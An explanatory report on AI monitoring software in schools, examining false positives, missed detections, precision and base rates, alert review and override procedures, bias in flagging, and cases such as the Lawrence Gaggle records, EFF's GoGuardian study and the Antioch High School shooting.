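# False Positives, Missed Detections and Override Rights in AI Student Monitoring

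## How schools monitor students with AI, and the two ways it goes wrong

AI student monitoring software scans what students write, search for and view on school accounts and devices, or the feeds from school cameras, and sends an adult an alert when something looks dangerous. Schools buy these systems mainly to find students who may harm themselves or others, and students who are being bullied or abused. The systems make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert about something that was no real concern, such as a violent line in a short story. A missed detection is a real concern that falls within the system's stated purpose but produces no alert.

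### The main kinds of system

The most common products scan text and track browsing. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) used US procurement records and an index of classroom technology to identify 14 companies that sell such monitoring to American schools, including Gaggle, GoGuardian, Lightspeed Systems and Securly. Twelve of the 14 offered to scan private communications such as emails and documents, and eleven offered to track web searches and visits. Some get this material through the school's Google or Microsoft accounts, others through a program on the laptop or a browser extension. Twelve advertised monitoring students around the clock, wherever they are. Smoothwall Monitor is a comparable product in the United Kingdom.

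These counts come from the companies' own websites as they stood in the first half of 2024, and at least one entry looks wrong. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies with no human reviewers, but Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes two rounds of human review.

AI chat tools are a newer source of text to scan. According to the reseller SoftwareOne, Lightspeed Alert now covers teenagers' accounts on Google's chatbot Gemini. Gaggle promotes this kind of monitoring by arguing that students are often more candid with a chatbot than with an adult they trust. The UK Safer Internet Centre, which publishes the guidance many British schools follow, wants monitoring systems to log the content that generative AI tools create. The amount of chat to scan depends on local policy. *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo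 and Karpas, 2026) reported that in September 2026 New York City barred most student-facing AI up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles put a one-year moratorium on generative AI for its roughly 378,000 students.

Weapon detection software analyzes images rather than text. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that checks footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the software estimates how likely a threat is, and Omnilert's staff review anything above a set threshold and decide what to pass on to school security personnel. VOLT, a rival system, works similarly. Its reviewers watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment (Education Week, 2025).

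### How widely schools use them

The best American figures come from *Hand in hand*, an October 2025 Center for Democracy & Technology report based on national surveys of teachers, students and parents. Of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, 89 percent said their school monitors students' online activity, and 87 percent of high-school students said the same. Only half of parents said so, and another quarter were not sure. The teachers' figure has stayed at 88 or 89 percent since the 2021–22 school year. Among teachers at schools that monitor, 39 percent said the monitoring continues outside school hours and 29 percent said it covers students' personal devices.

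The survey's definition covers both a teacher's live view of classroom screens and software that raises alerts, so the share of schools with AI alerts is probably lower than 89 percent. Similarly, the 36 percent of teachers who reported a weapons detection system may include some whose schools have only a walk-through scanner at the door.

Counts for single vendors are rougher. Newsday put the number of school districts using Gaggle at around 1,500 in 2025, and Gaggle advertises that it scanned 9 billion pieces of content in the 2025–26 school year. The consumer-technology columnist Komando (2026) puts GoGuardian's reach at about 27 million students in *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside*. Omnilert claims to serve more than 600 schools in 50 districts. In England, statutory safeguarding guidance requires every school to have appropriate monitoring, although close supervision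 by staff can be enough where the risk is low.

### One message, from keyboard to record

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school was chatting with classmates through a tool linked to her school email. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her before noon. Lurye (2025) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Vendors' published procedures describe the stages such a message passes through.

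The first is capture. Gaggle could scan the girl's message because she wrote it in a school account. It could not have scanned a message sent from a private account on her own phone, so a real threat sent that way would have been a missed detection before any AI was involved. Capture can also take in more than a student expects. Lurye reports that at a Florida school, Lightspeed's software picked up a threatening remark about a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted. It can also be hard to learn what a product captures. One answer on Gaggle's privacy page rules out monitoring of web browsers, but another describes monitoring of activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome.

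Software then scores the text. The simplest method searches for keywords, so a message containing "kill" will match regardless of context. Machine-learning models, including language models, can also weigh the surrounding words. Gaggle says it combines keywords with machine learning. A Lightspeed executive told Education Week that keyword scanning would swamp schools with false positives and that his product looks at context. But a model can use only the context that the software collects, so it would have missed the teasing if it had happened aloud at lunch. A student in Lawrence, Kansas, told Lurye that the system flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

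The system then raises an alert, or moves it to a higher level, if the score is above a threshold. A message that scores just below the threshold goes no further, even if it is serious.

Some vendors pay reviewers to look at flagged items before the school does. At Gaggle, one reviewer reads the surrounding text and discards what looks harmless, and a second decides how severe and urgent the rest is. These reviewers have no background on the student, which may guard against some prejudice but also means they lack what a teacher would know. Lightspeed's reviewers look for signs of an imminent threat, including a plan, access to a weapon and specific details. A joke that names a day of the week could seem to supply such a detail.

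Human review removes a great deal of what the software flags. Gaggle reports that 41 million items needed human review in 2020–21, and that about 0.0036 percent of cases that year were serious enough to report to an adult at the school. Elsewhere it says it analyses about 10 billion items a year. If the percentage refers to everything scanned, schools received roughly 360,000 alerts, and reviewers discarded about 99 of every 100 items the software sent them. Gaggle's wording could also mean 0.0036 percent of flagged items, but that would be only about 1,500 alerts nationwide, which is hard to believe when Lawrence alone later received more than 1,200 in ten months. A school cannot tell from the discard rate how many discarded items were false positives and how many were real concerns that reviewers missed.

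An alert can fail to reach the school. Gaggle emails the school's contacts about non-urgent items and phones them about urgent ones. If three attempts go unanswered and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, it asks the police to make a welfare check. An out-of-date phone number can therefore delay the response to a correct detection or lead to a police visit.

At the school, the alert goes to the safeguarding lead, the staff member who judges alerts about student safety. In England this is the designated safeguarding lead; in American schools it is often a principal or counsellor. The lead can find out things the software and the reviewer could not, such as that the girl's friends had been teasing her. The lead can still dismiss a real danger or act on a false alarm, and the law sometimes limits their discretion. A Tennessee statute passed in 2023 requires schools to report any threat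 of mass violence to the police immediately.

The response to an alert can do harm even when the alert was reasonable. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that he wished the school had treated the girl's message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". On that view, the alert was sound but the girl should not have been arrested. Cancelling an alert can also fail to stop the response. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, armed police responded to a gun alert after officials had cancelled it.

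The last step is record-keeping. After 30 days, Gaggle deletes material it judged harmless, but it keeps an incident until the student leaves the district, the contract ends or the district asks for a purge. A false positive that got past the reviewers can therefore stay on file for years, but the material that would reveal a reviewer's missed detection is deleted within a month.

### Who handles the alerts

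*Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), from the UK Safer Internet Centre, defines two arrangements that differ mainly in whether a vendor reviewer is involved. In active monitoring, the system generates alerts and the school acts on them. In pro-active monitoring, a specialist third party manages or helps manage the alerts, and may also support the intervention. The names are easy to confuse because "pro-active" describes the vendor's role, not the school's.

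According to the Centre, active monitoring works best in schools with enough staff to interpret the alerts and enough safeguarding expertise to rank them. Without these, a real concern can go unread among the false positives. Pro-active monitoring suits schools with many devices and spares staff many of the false positives, but the vendor then makes some of the errors, and the school cannot see them. The Centre tells schools to find out how a provider delivers the support, including whether any of it is automated. Under either arrangement, the school's leadership, governors and designated safeguarding lead remain responsible.

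The same product can provide both pro-active and active monitoring. The *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure* sets out how BPS101, a school district in Illinois, handles Lightspeed's four risk levels. Human reviewers check "high" alerts before principals see them, and "imminent" alerts may lead to a phone call. "Low" and "medium" alerts appear on a dashboard and require no action. A school's settings determine whether Lightspeed's reviewers cover its alerts at night, so a school can have pro-active monitoring during the school day and active monitoring afterwards without deliberately choosing this.

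### The four outcomes and the threshold

Every item a system scans has one of four outcomes. In the invented example below, a district's system scans a million messages, 100 of which reveal a real concern.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Real concern** | Correct detection: 90 | Missed detection: 10 |
| **No real concern** | False positive: 1,000 | Correctly ignored: 998,900 |

Sensitivity is the share of real concerns that produce an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real concerns, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8 percent. Both figures describe the same system on the same day, so a vendor's claim of "90 percent accuracy" means little unless the vendor specifies which measure it is using.

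Precision is so low because real concerns are rare. They make up only one in 10,000 of the messages the system scans, a proportion called the base rate. The software wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand, but there are so many harmless messages that false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If real concerns were ten times as common and the software no better, precision would rise to about 47 percent. A system can therefore have much higher precision in a vendor's trial, if the sample contains many worrying messages, than on ordinary schoolwork.

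All of these figures also depend on who decides what counts as a real concern. The Tennessee girl's mother thought her daughter's remark was stupid but harmless in context. A vendor might count the same alert as correct because an adult did need to speak to the girl. Readers can interpret a false-positive rate only if they know who judged the alerts and what test they applied.

A school that finds 1,000 false positives too many can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts them to 100. Some real concerns scored in the same range as the harmless messages, so the system now finds only 60 of the 100 real concerns instead of 90. Precision rises from 8 percent to about 38, but missed detections rise from 10 to 40. As long as the model stays the same, every message keeps its score, so raising the threshold can only remove alerts and lowering it can only add them. Neither change can reduce both false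 positives and missed detections. A threshold could separate the messages perfectly if every real concern scored higher than every harmless message, but a bad joke can easily score above a quiet goodbye from a student at risk. To reduce both errors at once, a school needs a better model, more of the conversation for the model to read, or a person who checks.

### Override, challenge and change of settings

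People who find a mistake can respond in three ways, which discussions of these systems often fail to distinguish. Authorised staff can override an alert by cancelling, downgrading or upgrading it against the system's rating. In BPS101, a principal does this after finding that a "high" alert is benign given what the school knows. A student or parent can challenge an alert, or a decision based on it, by asking the school to explain, correct or reverse it. A change of settings, such as a new threshold or a shorter keyword list, affects what the system flags from then on for every student it covers.

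An episode in Lawrence shows why challenging an alert, overriding it and changing the software's settings are not interchangeable. Gaggle's software mistook photographs by members of a photography class for nudity and deleted them from the students' Google Drives, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Those who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the alert was wrong, which was an informal challenge. If the school accepted their evidence and dropped the matter, that would be an override. Neither would have stopped the software from flagging later photographs. The district had to adjust the settings to do that, and Lurye reports that it later did. New settings alone do not restore a deleted photograph or clear a student's record.

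Settings also need the tightest control of the three, because a change made to spare one class a false alarm applies to everyone. A filter loosened for photography students is also more likely to miss a real intimate picture of a classmate that someone is circulating. *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* recommends logging every change so that no individual can alter the system alone.

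## Counting false positives

Before a school can count its false positives, its staff have to agree on what one is. Suppose a safeguarding lead opens three alerts. One student has written a homework essay about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. Another has told a friend that Friday's chemistry test is going to kill him. A third has written that she has felt hopeless since her grandfather died, and her counselor already knows this and sees her every week. The lead might close all three as "no action needed", but only the first two are false positives. The third alert correctly identified a student in distress, even though it required no new action.

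### Outcome codes

Six codes are enough to keep these outcomes apart. Whoever closes an alert picks one.

| Code | When to use it | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real, new action | Someone was at risk, and the school did something it would not otherwise have done | A search for overdose amounts, followed by a call home | Correct alert |
| 2. Real, no new action | Someone was at risk, but help was already in place or watching was enough | The grieving girl | Correct alert |
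| 3. Schoolwork or research | The student was studying, writing fiction or looking something up | The *Romeo and Juliet* essay | False positive |
| 4. Joke or misconduct | The student was joking, exaggerating or breaking a rule, and nobody was at risk | The chemistry test; a search for a blocked game | False positive |
| 5. Misreading | The software mistook a word or image, or picked up text the student neither wrote nor saw | The surname "Cox" taken for an obscenity | False positive |
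| 6. Unresolved | Staff could not find out | The student has left and nobody can reach the family | Neither |

The code records whether there was a real concern, and the school's response belongs in a separate field. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations over four years. Hospitalizations are a poor measure of correct alerts, because some of those 72 students may not have needed a hospital and many of the other flagged students may have needed a counselor. Later outcomes are an equally poor measure. A suicidal student who gets help and comes to no harm belongs under code 1, because otherwise every successful intervention would count as a false positive.

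Staff may also want to count an alert as correct because something good came of it. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, by The Associated Press and The Seattle Times, reports that a principal in Vancouver, Washington, called in a sophomore over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In the same article, a counselor at another high school in the district said that alerts give her a chance to meet students she does not know. Those meetings may well be worth having, but the alert about the short story is still a code 3. Counting alerts as correct whenever they lead to a pleasant conversation would leave hardly any false positives.

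Codes 3 and 4 depend on the system's stated purpose, so the school should write that purpose down first. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (2023) describes software that reads students' answers in online tests and sends worrying ones to human reviewers. The software looks for harm to the student, harm to others, and harm by others. A school that adopted those three categories could easily classify swearing, which falls under none of them. A school that bought its software to catch pornography or attempts to get around the web filter would need another category, which would make some of its code 4 alerts correct.

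The student usually knows best what a message meant, but may have reason to hide it. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, an evaluation of a wellness chatbot for schools, describes a procedure that allows for both. When the chatbot detects a possible risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check whether the trigger was false. Schools could also ask students about ordinary alerts and have a second person check the denials.

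Two staff members should occasionally code the same batch of alerts separately. If one calls a dark poem schoolwork and the other calls it a real concern, the school's precision figure depends on who was on duty. The school should also list unresolved alerts separately, because the way they are counted changes the precision figure. If 30 of 100 alerts were real, 60 were false and 10 remain unresolved, precision is between 30 and 40 percent, and the school should report that range.

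### Precision before and after vendor review

In the earlier example, precision was only about 8 percent because the base rate was low. Suppose real concerns are half as common, so that a district's system scans 1,000,000 items a week and only 50 are real concerns. At 90 percent sensitivity, the software flags 45 of them. If its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that produce an alert, is 0.1 percent, it also raises about 1,000 false alerts on the 999,950 harmless items. Precision is then 45 out of 1,045, or about 4 percent.

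In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

By this formula, precision can improve substantially only if the false positive rate falls sharply. If the software found all 50 real concerns, precision would still be below 5 percent. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it only to about 8 percent. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could flag no more than about one in 22,000 harmless items.

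Few vendors could reach that level with software alone, so some pay reviewers. Suppose the reviewers in this example remove 95 percent of the false alerts and wrongly dismiss two of the true ones.

| | Software alone | After vendor review |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 45 | 43 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Real concerns missed | 5 | 7 |
| Precision | 4% | 46% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 86% |
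| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The school now reads 93 alerts a week instead of 1,045, and nearly half of them are real, but messages from two more students never reach it. O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six of the 14 monitoring companies advertise a human review team, or seven if Gaggle is counted. A school that buys from one of the others has to sort the alerts itself.

The last row of the table shows how a vendor could truthfully call this software "99.9% accurate". Accuracy is the share of all items that the system handles correctly, including the harmless items it ignores. The software correctly handles 45 real concerns and about 998,950 harmless items, or 99.9 percent of the million. A system that never raised an alert would miss all 50 real concerns but handle all 999,950 harmless items correctly. Its accuracy would be 99.995 percent, higher than the real system's with or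 without reviewers. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging a system that looks for rare events.

A rate per item also doesn't show how often students are affected. Over a 40-week school year, 50 false alerts a week come to 2,000. If the district has 20,000 students, that is one false alert for every ten students, and without the reviewers it would be two for every student. Alerts reached a similar scale in Vancouver, where nearly 2,200 students, about 10 percent of enrollment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. That figure includes real concerns and counts each student once, however many alerts they set off.

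The example assumes 50 real concerns, but no school knows its true number, and the number of alerts does not reveal it. The developers of the test-scanning software ran it on a random sample of ordinary answers, then used the scores to choose a cutoff that would send a fixed percentage of all answers to reviewers. With that kind of cutoff, reviewers get about the same amount of work in a week when 50 students are in danger as in a week when five are. The random sample is still the right place to measure a false positive rate, because it has the same mix of dull and worrying material as live use.

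### What the Lawrence records show

The best-documented count from a real school system comes from Lawrence, Kansas. Using data from a public records request, Lurye analyzed more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts from the district over ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework, about one-sixth of all alerts and roughly a quarter of the nonissues.

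Gaggle's human reviewers had already screened these alerts, so precision after review was a little over a third, as judged by the staff who received them. That is roughly comparable to the 46 percent in the invented example and far better than keyword software would manage alone. Staff still opened about 800 alerts that they thought did not matter.

"Nonissue" is the officials' word, and the published analysis does not give their criteria for it. If some of them used it for worries that needed no new action, true precision was higher. If they also dismissed students who were in trouble, precision was higher still, and the school's mistakes were counted as the software's. The remaining alerts, about 400, did not necessarily identify a danger. Officials in Lawrence have credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so most of the 400 were probably for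 something milder.

Schools should also calculate precision separately for each alert level, because non-urgent alerts can far outnumber urgent ones. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* reports that Gaggle made 408 detections in the first weeks after the district launched it in November 2023. Of these, 188 became alerts. The rest were minor matters such as profanity, which the system stores without notifying anyone. About 95 percent of the alerts were "Questionable Content", the non-urgent level, and nine were urgent. A single precision figure would therefore almost entirely reflect the non-urgent alerts, and would change little whether the urgent ones were nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

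A false positive can be reported as a success. During those weeks, threatening language in a student's email account set off a brief lockdown at Free State High School. Officials determined that nobody had made a threat, and the district announced that its safety system had "worked as intended". The staff may have responded sensibly to what they knew, but the alert was still a false positive. A district that leaves out every false alarm it handled well will undercount its false positives.

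The district also defended Gaggle by comparing it with the older content filter, which was running at the same time. Over the same weeks the filter made 546,572 keyword detections, and a spokesperson said that a large majority were false because the filter could not judge context. That is believable, but nobody had checked them one by one. The comparison shows that Gaggle produced much less to read, but not how many real concerns were among the detections Gaggle left out.

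The Lawrence records cannot yield a false positive rate, because that would require the number of harmless items Gaggle scanned. They come from one district, which had trouble training its staff and later changed the software's settings. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports that the district has since moved to a product called ManagedMethods. The figures are therefore of little use for judging the alerts its staff receive now. They remain valuable mainly because so few others exist. Lurye found that vendors do not disclose their rates of false alerts, and that the public learns them only where schools track the data.

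### Judging GoGuardian's flags from outside

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tried to get around that secrecy by collecting the flags. For *GoGuardian*, Maass, Barnett and Kelley used procurement records to pick 27 school districts of different sizes and regions, then filed public records requests for the web pages that GoGuardian had flagged. Eight districts supplied the data and two more supplied part of it. After GoGuardian said it had revised its keyword list in late 2022, the researchers went back to the eight and obtained full new datasets from three: Alvord and Lake Travis in Texas, and Imperial in California.

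Most of the data came from a feature called Flagged Activity, which matches words on a page against a list. Imperial has about 4,400 students, and in six days in March 2023 the feature flagged 9,387 of their website visits. About a third were searches for computer games or visits to game sites that try to get past school filters. Students also set off flags by visiting the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's website (44 times), reading Wikipedia and looking for jobs. Just over 100 searches were plainly about drugs, some of them about the risks. The researchers found no direct reference to suicide apart from a song title. There was a little pornography, including dozens of explicit drawings that someone viewed after school hours on two days.

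At Lake Travis, the keyword "colon" flagged more than 900 visits, including pages about punctuation and Christopher Columbus, whose Spanish name is Cristóbal Colón. GoGuardian reads a page's underlying code as well as its visible text. It flagged the National Archives' scans of the US Constitution because "bloody" and "Nazi" appeared in book titles that the student could not see. GoGuardian acknowledges in its support material that the feature makes "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise".

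Monitoring with machine learning also produced many false positives. GoGuardian's Smart Alerts feature is supposed to raise an alert only when the model is at least 50 percent confident that a page is explicit. If those confidence scores were reliable, at least half of the alerts should be right. In the dozens of Smart Alerts from Alvord, the researchers found only two cases of students looking at explicit material, along with a few accurate alerts about self-harm. The others included an online calculator and a search for how to stop thumb-sucking. A model will show this pattern if its developers tuned it on a sample with a far higher share of explicit pages than students' browsing contains, but the records are not enough to confirm that this was the reason.

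GoGuardian's separate suicide-prevention product, Beacon, looks considerably better. Union County, Florida, supplied about two dozen Beacon alerts, most of them triggered by searches such as "how to kill yourself". The false positives included an alert for a student who was looking for a crossword answer to "Western necktie" and landed on a page that offered "noose". Maass and colleagues suggest that Beacon does better because the language of self-harm is more specific. Two dozen alerts from one county are too few to support a rate, but they are a good reason not to treat the thousands of absurd flags from the keyword feature as a measure of how well GoGuardian detects suicide risk.

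The researchers had the address of each page, the time and the keywords, but not the student's name or history. That is enough to show that a page selling pig feed is not pornography, so the study is strong evidence of misreadings (code 5). It is much weaker evidence about schoolwork and jokes, because only someone who knows the student could say whether a visit to an article about suicidal thoughts was homework, curiosity or a cry for help. The study does not code every flag or give an overall false positive rate, and the researchers, who want this kind of flagging to end, chose the examples. Districts that ignored or refused the requests may also differ from those that answered.

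The number of flags also doesn't show how many students were flagged or how many alerts were sent. A student who reloads a game 30 times can produce 30 flags, and Flagged Activity is a list that administrators can browse, so a flag may never have reached anyone as an alert. The foundation announced that tens of thousands of students had been flagged for harmless content, but its datasets only support a count of tens of thousands of flagged visits. Because the email addresses were removed, the datasets can't show how many students made those visits.

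### Who receives the false positives

A group of students can receive more false positives because the software misclassifies their writing more often or because it scans more of it. O'Daffer and colleagues point to the second reason when they note that students whose only computer comes from school are monitored more heavily. They also warn that algorithmic bias may put marginalized students at greater risk of being flagged, but they inferred this from how such software works and did not measure flags. To measure unequal error, a researcher would need to know how many harmless items each group produced and how many of those the software flagged.

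**LGBTQ students.** Maass and colleagues found that GoGuardian, which schools use to monitor students, flagged any website containing the word "lesbian" until early 2023. The company then removed LGBTQ terms from its list, but the software kept flagging pages about sexuality because they tend to contain "sex" and "sexual". In about a month at Lake Travis, it flagged more than 75 pages with words such as "gay" or "transgender" in their addresses, including a newspaper article on job discrimination. At Alvord, administrators received a Smart Alert that a student had opened an "Am I gay?" quiz, which the software classed as explicit.

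These are false positives, and they involve a subject LGBTQ students have particular reason to read about. They can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for LGBTQ students because the records do not identify who was reading. Monitoring can also out students, even when an alert is correct. According to Newsday, the Vancouver records potentially outed at least six students to school officials, and in Durham, North Carolina, an advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to their family. If that student really was at risk, the Durham alert belongs under code 1, and a count of false positives would not include the harm it caused.

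**Dialect and second-language writers.** There is little direct evidence about false positives for these writers. GoGuardian's earlier keyword list contained Spanish slang, so the software flagged menus offering *huevos rancheros*, because *huevos* ("eggs") can also mean testicles, and pages about Palo Alto College, because of *palo* ("stick"). Such flags almost disappeared after the company removed foreign-language terms from the list. But these flags came from misreading Spanish web pages, not learners' English. The study's misspelling cases are more relevant. In one, a Smart Alert followed a student's attempt to spell a wrestler's name, which came out as "physco". Writers who misspell more words could plausibly set off more of these alerts, but neither the GoGuardian data nor the published Lawrence figures separate students by dialect or first language. A district could test this cheaply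 by running a few thousand harmless assignments through the software and comparing the flags for English learners and other students.

In one 30-day period at Imperial, GoGuardian flagged 43 songs on Spotify, usually for slurs or swearing in the lyrics, and 85 percent of them were by Black artists. Without knowing what else students played, we can't tell whether the software singled those artists out, and the figure covers the race of the musicians, not of the students listening. Maass and colleagues also cite a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 48 percent of Black students and 55 percent of Hispanic students said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble over a flag, compared with 41 percent of white students. That gap is worrying, but the survey question can't show whether it comes from the software, the way adults respond, or real differences in what the software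 found.

The clearest measurement of a racial gap in false alarms comes from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, a tool that predicted which middle-school students would fail to graduate on time. It used more than 40 facts about each student, including race and family income, but did not read students' messages. Todd Feathers reported for The Markup in 2023 that the state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

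In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used records of about 215,000 students and found that the prediction system overestimated nearly every student's risk of dropping out, but more so for white students than for non-white students. Among students with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, it gave white students a score of about 35 percent and non-white students about 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore help white students before non-white students at equal risk.

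Both findings can be true, because "false alarm rate" can mean two things. The table below uses Wisconsin's 2019–20 graduation rates, about 75 percent for Black students and 94 percent for white students. The numbers of students labeled high-risk are invented.

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduated on time | 750 | 940 |
| Labeled high-risk | 400 | 80 |
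| Labeled high-risk but graduated | 220 | 55 |
| Share of graduates wrongly labeled | 29% | 6% |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 55% | 69% |

A Black student who was going to graduate is almost five times as likely as a white one to get the label, yet the label is more likely to be right when a Black student gets it. The 42-point gap fits with Perdomo and colleagues' results if the state was measuring the share of graduates it had wrongly labeled. Part of the conflict is unavoidable. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) explains that several common measures of fairness cannot all hold at once when base rates differ between groups, so somebody has to choose which one matters most. For a student wrongly suspected of planning violence, the share of harmless students who get flagged surely matters more than the share of flags that are correct.

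The effect of the wrong labels on Wisconsin's students is unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did with the scores. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that a high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but their margin of error ranged from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, telling districts it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

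Software that scans messages uses different data and looks for different things, so Wisconsin's gap cannot be applied to it, but differences in its error rates can be measured the same way. GoGuardian has told US senators that it collects no demographic data on individual students, so it cannot calculate error rates by group. A school district already holds that information and could match it to its outcome codes. Madaio and colleagues caution that gathering demographic data can threaten the privacy of the groups it is meant to protect, so the district would do better to match the records internally and publish only totals, leaving out any group small enough for a reader to recognize a student.

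## Finding missed detections

Schools find false positives when they review alerts, but a missed detection produces no alert, and nobody routinely reads the hundreds of thousands of items that the software didn't flag. A district that knows of no missed detections may have excellent software or may never have checked for them.

### Four places where a concern gets lost

Many concerns never enter the monitoring system, so lowering the threshold won't detect them. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, whose school software covered school accounts and school devices, in English and Spanish, but nothing on students' own phones. Software like this can miss a newly arrived student who writes only in Vietnamese. *Summary of proposed changes for the 2026 Filtering and Monitoring definitions*, which explains updates to the British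 guidance, warns that most pupils' online activity now takes place in apps rather than browsers, and that schools often assume wider coverage than they have.

The software reads other concerns but scores them below the threshold, often because the student mentioned the problem only in passing. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) gives the example of a girl who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and adds that her arm hurts, because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. None of the 17 AI safety systems in that audit had a category for a user who reveals that someone else is harming them. Those systems protect chatbots. School software can cover such disclosures, as the test-scanning software described earlier does when it treats "My dad beats me" as a reason for an alert. A school can check for this gap before it tests anything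 by reading the vendor's list of categories.

A vendor reviewer can also dismiss a real concern. The school sees nothing in this case either, so it needs the vendor's records to tell a reviewer's mistake from a low score.

Finally, an alert can go unread. The system did raise an alert, so this is not strictly a missed detection, but the student is no better off. Schools should count unread alerts separately, because the remedy is more staff time or a correct phone number, not a change to the software.

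### The Antioch High School shooting

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded at least one other and then killed himself. The district had used Omnilert's gun detection software in all its schools since February 2024 and had spent about $1 million on it, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. The software raised no alert about the shooter's pistol.

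The district and the company explained the missed detection differently. A district spokesperson said that the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the weapon was not visible to the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *Schools AI gun detector failed to detect gun in Nashville school shooting*. The company later said that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which was pointing at a different part of the room, according to WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*.

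These accounts imply different causes. If the pistol was in the picture but too small to recognize, the software scored it too low, and a closer camera or a better model might have helped. If the pistol was outside the picture, no model could have found it. The camera's recording should show which account is right. Omnilert points out that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns soon afterwards. That is good evidence that the software was running, but it does not show that it could have recognized a pistol where the shooter stood.

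Omnilert says its system did not malfunction. But the school's purpose was to detect guns on its premises, so the system's failure to alert was still a missed detection. A student the gunman wounded sued the company on May 1, 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, his complaint quotes marketing that promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired". The complaint also accuses the installer, System Integrations, of negligence in configuring and testing the system.

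The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second detection system, from Evolv, in its middle and high schools. More cameras might not have prevented the first shots. Omnilert believes that the shooter kept the gun hidden until he fired, and Fraser told Musa that the software usually takes up to 20 seconds to start an emergency response after detecting a weapon.

### Research on alarming test answers

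The most useful figures on how many concerns fall below a threshold come from the test-scanning software, which sends a fixed share of answers to human reviewers. *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* reports that the developers accepted "a very large number of false positives" to catch more real cases.

The developers tested the software on 1,000 answers that experts had already confirmed as alarming, and counted how many scored high enough to reach a reviewer. They compared three models: one based on word frequencies, a neural network like their previous one, and a small language model. The last column below is calculated from their estimate that about 120 answers in every million are alarming.

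| Share sent to review | Word-frequency model caught | Earlier neural network caught | Language model caught | False positives per million answers (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 61.3% | 92.2% | 96.3% | about 380 |
| 0.1% | 69.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% | about 880 |
| 0.5% | 83.7% | 96.6% | 99.2% | about 4,900 |
| 1% | 88.0% | 96.9% | 99.6% | about 9,900 |
| 4% | 94.1% | 98.0% | 99.9% | about 39,900 |

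The language model caught as many cases with 0.1 percent of answers under review as the earlier network did with 2 percent. If the share were raised from 0.1 to 4 percent, reviewers would have to read 39,000 more answers per million and would find about three more alarming ones.

These catch rates are probably higher than the software would achieve in live use, because a person or an earlier version of the software had already found the 1,000 alarming answers. If students also express distress in a way that nobody has recognized, the sample contains no examples of it, and the software could miss every such answer without lowering its measured catch rate.

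The estimate of how common alarming answers are has the same weakness. Ormerod and Harris (2018), in *Neural network approach to classifying alarming student responses to online assessment*, used a model to score 200,014 typical answers. Reviewers read the 200 with the most alarming scores and found 14 real cases, but nobody read the other 199,814. From the model's catch rate on known cases, Ormerod and Harris inferred that the whole set held 15 to 17, and they put the overall rate at 77 to 90 per million. The 2023 paper cites this work for its higher figure of 120 per million.

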